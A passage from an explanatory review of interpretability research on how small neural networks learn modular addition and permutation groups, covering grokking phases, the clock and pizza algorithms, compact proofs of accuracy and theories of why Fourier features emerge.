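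- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network comes to depend on the trigonometric method, even for examples that it had already memorised.
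- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

So the network builds the method gradually, well before its test accuracy jumps. Until the cleanup, the remains of memorisation outweigh the method's effect on the network's output. Keeping only the five key frequencies before the cleanup made the network more accurate than keeping all of them. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network did not form the method at all.

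These measures show that a network learns to add gradually, even though grokking looks sudden, but they do not explain the timing of the jump. They can be calculated only in retrospect, because the key frequencies are not known until the end of training. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but even that would track progress without predicting when the jump will come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) similarly criticises the phases for describing training at a high level without explaining the underlying dynamics of optimisation.

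### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) at MIT reported a second trigonometric method, found in networks very similar to Nanda and colleagues'. They called it the pizza, and Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight and so cannot multiply them together. Both kinds of transformer reached full accuracy and usually arranged their inputs in circles.

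A pizza network takes the midpoint of the two input points, which lies somewhere inside the circle:

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line. It has to double the angle to do this, and absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons can produce an absolute value between them, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The resulting score is nearly the same as the clock's:

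$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The last score is low because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre, where all the lines meet. On the circle for k = 2 they are closer together and the score is 0.90, so using several frequencies has an additional benefit in a pizza network. Modulo 113, 60 + 80 and 70 + 70 both equal 27, but a pizza at frequency 14 would give that answer only 7% of the full score for 60 + 80, compared with 100% for 70 + 70.

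Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in a network with constant attention, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they cut the constant-attention network down to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Its overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, whereas the ordinary network still got everything right with three.

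For each circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, although the network was not using the clock. A figure near that is expected because the squared correlation between the two formulas is 8/π², so the clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even if the scores followed the pizza formula exactly. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have accepted the fit and attributed the rest to noise. Nanda and colleagues' figures, 93% to 98% for the combinations that feed the scores, are too high for a network using only the pizza method.

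Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, from none to all. Networks with little of it mostly learned the pizza and networks with a lot mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that attention can easily multiply and the layers of neurons can easily take absolute values. This is only a tendency, since after several tries they found a very wide network with full attention that had learned the pizza.

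Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their methods for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues' study among others, but that description is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

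### One method or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13.

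A prime like 113 has no such lists, but a frequency can play a similar role. A neuron with frequency k is active for answers that lie near each other on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Clock and pizza networks produce these sets differently, but both combine them in the final scores.

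The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The number grows only with the logarithm of n. When McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. And with n = 66, which has factors, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. This is good evidence on the what-if test, because the theory says correctly what happens when the modulus changes. However, networks with a single layer of neurons and no embedding table use about n/2 frequencies,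 and McCracken and colleagues say that they do not know why adding a layer or a table changes this.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by most of the same group, goes further and claims that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. The researchers downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and examined the values that go into its neurons. For one frequency, more than 99% of the variance lay in two dimensions, where the values formed a disc, as they do when a pizza network adds two points on a circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable on the paper's measure of how neurons respond to the two inputs.

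They also prove that the clock's arrangement cannot occur at this stage if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. But this assumption already excludes products of the two waves, which the clock needs, so the argument depends mainly on their measurements. They measured the neurons' inputs, whereas Zhong and colleagues mostly measured the network's output scores. Both sets of results can be right if clock networks start with a pizza's disc and then remove most of the dependence on a − b. In that case, the neurons would do more of the multiplying, and the attention heads less, than Nanda and colleagues' account suggests.

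Whether the clock and the pizza count as one method depends on the question. Both give correct answers on unseen pairs because both score answers by waves that peak together at a + b, so the shared description is enough to explain that success. The difference matters when explaining how a network gets 27 from 60 and 80, because this sum is harder than 70 + 70 for the pizza but not for the clock.

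### What the identity explains

The identity explains correctness on unseen pairs best. If p is prime, a sum of cosines with positive strengths is highest only at c = a + b, for every a and b. Any system that scores answers this way must add correctly, whether it is a transformer or a set of rotating wheels, so the account passes the constraint test. The condition on p is necessary because on a 12-hour clock, for example, frequency 2 alone gives one o'clock and seven o'clock the same score. The account also passes the direction test, since cosine scores guarantee correct answers, while the memorised table gives correct answers without cosine scores.

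A real network only approximates the formula. The 5% of variance that the five cosines leave unexplained could in principle produce a wrong answer when the top scores are close, and ruling this out without running every pair requires a formal proof about the weights. The necessity is a property of the formula, and the ablations and replaced neurons connect the formula to the network. They also answer the question about 27 by showing which internal quantities produce the score and how removing them changes it.

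The identity helps much less with the two questions about training. Zhong and colleagues' experiments with attention partly explain why a network learns the clock and not the pizza, but they rely on what attention and neurons can compute easily, not on the identity. The identity also doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' five networks ended up with different sets of frequencies. It works equally well for frequencies 14 and 15, so one network must have ended up with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 because of its random initialization and its training.

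## Proofs that a trained network is accurate

The cosine formula only approximates Nanda and colleagues' network, so it does not prove that the network is always right. Running the network on every pair would show whether it is, but the record of those runs would fail the restatement test as an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using what researchers know about a network's workings to avoid running most of the inputs. If the researchers' account of the network is right, the proof should become much shorter. In episode 40 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), Gross discusses such proofs as a benchmark for interpretability research.

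### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no layer of neurons. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs right. They all used much the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

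Each proof has a calculation and a general argument. The calculation gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or bound, for one particular network. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind. Nearly all of the proof's length comes from the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. Where they don't know what some part of the network contributes, they assume the contribution that would lower accuracy the most.

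In the input 10, 20, 50, 30, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These also have 50 as their largest number and 30 as their last, and contain at most one other number from the original four, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible numbers at each position, not with its fourth power, so they call this the cubic proof.

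Shorter proofs rely more on how the trained networks work. Because numbers far below the largest receive little attention, Gross and colleagues can group them together and assume the worst case for the whole group. They can also replace the large matrix that determines attention with a much simpler one in which only the size of each number matters. They tried 102 strategies in all, including these four:

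| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions were correct. For the proof that runs every input, these are the 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Most of the reduction in length comes from a property of every transformer with one layer of attention and no neurons, so the proof reveals little about what these particular networks learned. The shorter proofs reveal more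 but guarantee much lower accuracy, only 0.0003% for one strategy with about 2²¹ operations.

The bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the description better. In some proofs, for example, Gross and colleagues reduced the attention matrix to its strongest direction, and the bound tended to be higher when that direction was more dominant. But small departures from the description can greatly weaken a proof. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices. Simplifying the product causes little error, but simplifying the four matrices separately leaves a small error in each. Gross and colleagues don't know how these errors combine, so they have to assume that the errors reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

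They call these leftovers structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem should get worse in networks with more layers. They suggest settling for guarantees that hold for typical errors but not the worst ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, writes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it hopes to verify networks with a mathematical kind of explanation.

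### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

A layer of neurons makes short proofs harder, because researchers can't multiply the matrices on either side of a ReLU into one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for pizza networks that add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the neurons in such a network double an angle, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out from the weights how the neurons do it.

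Each neuron mainly handles one frequency and has a phase φ, which determines where on the circle it responds most strongly. The wave that it adds to the scores has almost exactly twice that phase. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore close to calculating an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

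The right-hand side is the score the trigonometric method needs, apart from the pizza's extra factor. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve on the left. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. The gaps between phases therefore bound the error for all inputs at once, and the work needed to calculate this bound grows only with the number of neurons plus p.

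The account passes the component test, since each term in the sum is a neuron. For the what-if test, it implies that removing neighbouring neurons from one stretch of the circle should do more harm than removing the same number from all around it. However, Yip and colleagues aimed only to show that the error is smaller than the typical size of the integral, which is not enough to prove that the right answer always gets the highest score.

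They also found that the networks use weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves compensate for the pizza method's weakness when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. This explains why the scores of some pizza networks look more like those of a clock network than the pizza formula predicts.

### Representations or cosets

Short proofs have also played a part in a dispute about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to output xy, the single permutation that has the same effect as doing y and then x. The order matters, unlike in addition. Two teams studied the same kind of network, with one layer of neurons, and disagreed about how it computes xy.

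A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members:

$$\rho(x)\,\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$$

The rotations in the clock method are a representation of addition modulo p by 2 × 2 matrices. For S₅, each of the five objects can be given its own axis in five-dimensional space, and each permutation is then represented by the matrix that rearranges the axes in the same way. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. On the four-dimensional space perpendicular to that vector, they give the standard representation, which cannot be split into smaller representations.

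Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use representations. In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. If z is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In one of their S₅ networks, two representations explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the input and output weights, but only 59% of the variance in the scores.

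*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup divide S₅ into five sets of 24. If the fixed permutation is applied second, the permutations are grouped by where they send the object in place 1. If it is applied first, they are grouped by which object ends up in place 1.

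A neuron can use cosets to check whether xy moves an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when y moves the object from place 1 to the place from which x fills place 5. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place from which x fills place 5 and subtracts the value of the place where y puts the object. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If y still puts the object in place 2 but x fills place 5 from place 1, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and this positive output rules out every answer that moves an object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so other neurons must detect those cases. Enough checks of this kind leave only one permutation.

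In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects, removing the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices that record whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. They also proved that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the trace, so Chughtai and colleagues' main evidence is consistent with both coset counting and matrix multiplication.

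### What the bounds decided

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the matter with short proofs. They found a pattern that both teams had missed. In the networks' representations there are small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves, which Wu and colleagues call ρ-sets. The standard representation of S₅, for example, has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, and together these neurons give answer z the score

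$$f(z)=-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

where a is a vector that all the neurons share. The inputs and the answer enter the formula only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is correct. This is a symmetry: changing x and y rearranges the scores of the 120 answers but doesn't change the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. A single run of an idealised network that follows the formula exactly therefore shows how large this lead is for all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues then limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and count the pairs for which the lead is too large for the difference to matter.

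Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every pair through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed accuracies of about 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with a bound close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The coset proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. They give no separate proof for the representation account, which leaves out how the neurons would multiply the matrices.

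The bounds of zero do not refute the coset account, because it leaves many of the weights unspecified and Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about those. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that turning an informal account into a proof always involves choices. A low bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found a good proof yet, although a high bound is good evidence for an account.

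Algebra did more than the bounds to settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues prove that the weights connecting an input to a neuron follow the pattern they describe if and only if those weights both fit a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but they lacked an account of how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues give one, and the high bounds support it for about half of the networks.

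Wu and colleagues also learned from the failed proofs. In 45 of the 100 networks, they found that the neurons did not share the vector a, or that some pairs of vectors were missing. These networks were still accurate, but Wu and colleagues do not fully understand why. On the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks departed from the account.

Experiments on the networks had not distinguished between the accounts. Stander and colleagues, for example, replaced ReLU with the absolute value and took the resulting fall in loss as evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated this and the other interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Those networks can't use cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0. Every intervention still changed the results in the same direction as in the original experiments.

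### Whether brevity explains

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts. Both are logically sound, but only the second shows why something is so. Philosophers now draw a similar distinction among proofs in pure mathematics.

Lange gives an example involving a calculator, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Type any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards, such as 123321 or 147741, and the result is divisible by 37. Someone could prove this by checking all 16 such numbers, but it would still look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

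$$111111a+12210d=1221\,(91a+10d)$$

and 1221 is 33 × 37. This proof identifies what the 16 numbers have in common. The ρ-set proof does the same for 14,400 pairs of permutations, whereas running every pair is like checking the calculator numbers one at a time.

The better proof is also shorter, but its length isn't what makes it explain. The usual proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 takes only two steps: the formula holds for 1, and if it holds for one number it holds for the next. Lange argues that this proof does not explain the formula, because one could just as well start from 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If proofs of this kind explained, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, so they would fail the direction test.

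Gross and colleagues' results also show that a shorter proof does not always reflect a better understanding of the network. Part of the saving in the cubic proof comes from storing intermediate results for reuse, which requires no new understanding of it. Simplifying the attention matrix halved the unexplained dimensions but made the proof about twice as long. Whether a proof counts as simple also depends on the measure used. The program "run every input and count the right answers" takes a long time to run, but it would count as simple if simplicity meant having a short description.

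Mark Steiner suggested a different criterion in 1978. He thought that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that one can see how the result would change if the property were different. Yip and colleagues' proof comes close to meeting this criterion, because it shows how wider gaps between the phases would loosen the limit on the error. Wu and colleagues' proof meets it less well, because the proof fails when the neurons do not share the vector a, but the network is still accurate, so the symmetry is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary.

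Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a longer list of criteria in *Evaluating Explanations*. They collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They give the most weight to three: simplicity, success with data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

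$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where k measures its complexity. Compact proofs involve a similar trade-off between the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them with three other methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders (which break a network's internal activity into simpler features) and experiments that trace causes through a network. They conclude that compact proofs take many of the virtues into account and are a promising approach. Jaburi is also one of the authors of Wu and colleagues' paper. The rating applies to the method in general, so a particular compact proof could still be a poor explanation.

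None of these proofs explains why training produced the network, because they all start from the finished weights. Wu and colleagues' account does offer a clue to why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Explaining why training favours the circuit with fewer neurons still requires a theory of training.

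## Group symmetry and the learning of Fourier features

A network can add modulo p perfectly without clean waves in its weights. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct one with two neurons for each pair of inputs. Two signals indicate whether each input matches its half of the pair. One neuron squares the sum of these signals, and the other squares their difference. Subtracting the second square from the first leaves a positive number if both inputs match and zero otherwise, so the two neurons store one entry of the addition table. Modulo 113, this takes 25,538 neurons. Each list of weights in these neurons has a single nonzero entry, so it contains every frequency in equal strength.

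So a network can give correct answers without Fourier features, and something other than correctness must lead training to them. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the size of the weights, the path of training, and the symmetries of addition.

### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues study networks with one layer of squaring neurons. Each neuron has a list of weights u for the first input, a list v for the second and a list w for the answers, and adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of answer c. The margin of a network is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, on the pair where that lead is smallest. Doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks of the same size. Here the size is the L₂,₃ norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weights:

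$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i \|(u_i,v_i,w_i)\|^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

The theorem assumes that p is an odd prime, that the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and that the margin covers all p² pairs. The largest margin at size 1 is then

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

and every network that reaches it has two properties:

- In each active neuron, u, v and w are cosines of one shared frequency and equal height, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w.
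- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof replaces the margin with something easier to calculate, the average lead of the right answer over all wrong answers and all pairs. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. If û(k) is the strength and phase of frequency k in u, one neuron contributes

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k\neq 0}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k)$$

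Waves of different frequencies cancel when summed over all pairs, so only terms with matching frequencies remain in this sum. Each term is a product of three strengths, but the limit on size applies to the sum of their squares, which favours concentrating the weights on one frequency. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 71% of what it would be with one. Each product then falls to 35%, and the two add up to 71% of the single-frequency total. Dividing the weights evenly among all 56 frequencies modulo 113 gives only 13% of that total.

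The margin can never exceed the average lead. Morwani and colleagues build a network of single-frequency neurons in which the right answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount on every pair, so its margin equals its average lead. This network has the largest possible margin, and any other network with that margin must also have equal leads. A memorised table has the same equal leads, and its scores contain every frequency in equal strength, so a network with the largest margin must contain every frequency.

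The theorem passes the constraint test for networks that have the largest margin, however they came to have it. To connect it with training, Morwani and colleagues use an earlier result by Colin Wei and colleagues, who showed that if training minimises the loss plus a penalty on weight size, the best possible solutions approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. But gradient descent may not find the best possible solution. For training without a penalty, other researchers have proved only that, once the loss is low enough, the weights of such networks tend towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for a largest margin but may not have the largest margin overall.

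In an experiment modulo 71 with 500 squaring neurons and a small L₂,₃ penalty, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. The pattern largely held with ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a setup the proof does not cover. There, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's power.

The prediction that every frequency appears fits other networks less consistently. It matches the count of about n/2 frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found but could not explain in networks with one layer of neurons and no embedding table. But Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies out of 56. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version of this prediction for certain other groups, including S₅, where every representation except the trivial one should appear. In one of Chughtai and colleagues'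 networks on S₅, however, two representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the input and output weights.

### Waves from invariance

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives waves without using margins. It starts from a network whose output is invariant to a group of changes to its input. The simplest case is one neuron that reads d numbers arranged in a ring, multiplies them by weights W, adds the products, and outputs a function of the size of the total. Suppose rotating the ring by one place never changes the output.

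Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the weights the other way, so the neuron with rotated weights computes the same function as before. The theorem's main assumption, which Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries, now does most of the work. For a neuron like this one, it means that two sets of weights with the same length and the same function can differ only by a constant factor c of absolute value 1. Each weight is therefore c times its neighbour. After d steps the ring closes, so c^d = 1, and if the weights are not all zero they must have the form

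$$W(g)=W(0)\,e^{2\pi i k g/d}$$

for some whole number k. The real and imaginary parts of this are a cosine and a sine. The general theorem covers any finite group. If a model has unitary symmetries, is invariant to the group, and has weights that satisfy a condition playing the part of "not all zero", then each block of weights is a fixed matrix times a representation that cannot be split into smaller ones. If the blocks are also orthogonal to each other and suitably scaled, every such representation appears, and the weights form the complete Fourier transform of the group.

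This argument requires complex weights. The only real numbers of absolute value 1 are 1 and −1, so a real neuron that met the same conditions could have only constant weights or weights that alternate in sign. Two real neurons can together behave like a complex one, but the theorem does not explain why they would. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether attention fits their framework.

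The result for deep networks also requires the later layers to give each first-layer neuron a different coefficient, at least near zero. The network that stores the addition table shows why. Adding s to one input and subtracting it from the other does not change the network's answers, so it has the invariance. But shifting its weights in this way exchanges neurons with one another instead of multiplying each one by a factor. The network can be invariant without waves because its neurons are interchangeable, as they are in most networks.

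The theorem passes the constraint test for the models that it covers. The direction test is harder, because the converse also holds. If the weights form a wave and the output depends only on the size of the total, rotating the input multiplies the total by a factor of absolute value 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Each property therefore implies the other, and the direction of the explanation has to come from how the network was trained. In their experiments, Marchetti and colleagues penalised their models for giving different outputs to an input and a transformed copy of it, and the trained weights revealed the multiplication tables of groups with six and eight members. There the demand for invariance came before the waves and explains them. Training a network to add includes no such penalty. The network gets only the answers to its training pairs, and it becomes invariant to opposite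 shifts on the other pairs when it starts to get them right.

### Which frequencies win

Neither theorem describes the route from random weights to waves. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, follow it for two-layer networks whose weights start very close to zero. In their approximation each neuron is either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active, and training alternates between two steps:

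1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction of highest utility, which measures how well its output matches the error that the active neurons leave. Its weights grow at a rate set by that utility, until the first neuron becomes large enough to matter.
2. That neuron becomes active, the loss drops, and the active neurons adjust until the loss levels off. The remaining error gives the dormant neurons a new utility.

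The loss therefore comes down like a staircase. To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number a by a fixed list of numbers x, the template, rotated by a places, and the network has to output x rotated by a + b places. Before any neuron becomes active, a squaring neuron has the utility

$$\text{utility}=\frac{2}{p^3}\sum_{k\neq0}X_k^3\;U_kV_kW_k\cos\delta_k$$

Here X_k is the strength of frequency k in the template, U_k, V_k and W_k are its strengths in the neuron's three lists of weights, and δ_k is the mismatch between the phases. This is the product from the margin theorem, weighted by the template. Its highest value is proportional to the cube of the strongest frequency's strength in the template, so the neurons learn that frequency first. Fitting a frequency removes its term from the sum, so the neurons then learn the next strongest. The minimum wait for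 each new frequency is proportional to the inverse cube of its strength, so other things being equal it is eight times as long for a frequency half as strong.

Kunin and colleagues tried this with p = 20 and a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Under gradient descent, the network learned the waves in that order and stayed close to the predicted curves. This is good evidence for the theory on the what-if test, since the theory implies that changing the template would change the order. However, they have proved that their approximation converges to gradient flow for only a much simpler kind of linear network. For addition, they have shown the agreement numerically.

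On the standard task, the theory predicts no order in which frequencies are learned, because the template is a single 1 among zeros and every frequency in it has the same strength. The random initial weights therefore determine which frequency a neuron learns. He and colleagues analyse how this happens inside a single neuron, whose initial weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger, and if its phase in the output weights is closer to twice its phase in the input weights. Its lead widens because, under gradient flow, each of the three strengths grows in proportion to the product of the other two. They prove that the frequency with the best start grows exponentially faster than its competitors until it dominates the neuron, and they call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

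This partly explains why Nanda and colleagues' five networks ended up with different frequencies, but not why they used so few. In He and colleagues' network modulo 23, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, as one would expect if the frequencies competed separately within each neuron. The use of only five of 56 possible frequencies suggests that the neurons of a transformer do not settle on frequencies independently, perhaps because they all take their input from the same embedding table.

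Wang and colleagues object that starting an analysis by writing the weights as sums of waves presupposes that waves matter to addition. They instead work out which statistics of the training data enter the largest terms of the gradient, and derive the selection of frequencies from these. The objection seems too strong, since any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, whatever the task. But the frequencies evolve separately only because waves of different frequencies cancel over the full set of pairs. With 30% of the pairs, they cancel only approximately, and a theory that starts from the training data can be used to study how much this matters.

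The table compares the assumptions with the conditions in which Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer.

| | Margin theorem | Invariance theorem | Small-weights theory | Nanda and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer of squaring neurons | Complex weights with unitary symmetries | One layer of squaring neurons | Attention and ReLU |
| Data | All pairs | None | All pairs | 30% of pairs |
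| Starting point | Largest possible margin | Exact invariance | Weights close to zero | Ordinary random weights |
| Training | None | None | Gradient flow on squared error | Finite steps with weight decay |

The second row matters most for grokking. A theorem that assumes the network trains on every pair can explain why the weights contain waves, but not why a network is right on pairs it wasn't trained on.

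### Learning the laws of addition

Hyeonbin Hwang and Yeachan Park put the task's own symmetries at the centre. In addition modulo p, x + y equals y + x (commutativity), and (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z) (associativity). Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, claim that a network generalises when it acquires these laws. They divide training into three stages:

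- **Memorisation.** The network fits its training examples.
- **Symmetry acquisition.** Its predictions come to obey the laws, and it starts to get unseen pairs right.
- **Geometric organisation.** Weight decay squeezes the embeddings into a few dimensions, where they form circles.

Their main networks were one-layer transformers that learned from 30% of the pairs modulo 113, with weight decay. To measure how far a network violates commutativity, they compare the probabilities P that it gives the 113 answers for (x, y) with the probabilities Q that it gives them for (y, x):

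$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c\Big[P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}+Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}\Big]$$

This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For associativity, they compared the final predictions from the two routes to x + y + z. They also studied five other operations modulo p, six tasks about distances in a graph and two about comparing people's attributes, such as height. In a graph, for example, the distances along a shortest path must sum to the distance between its endpoints.

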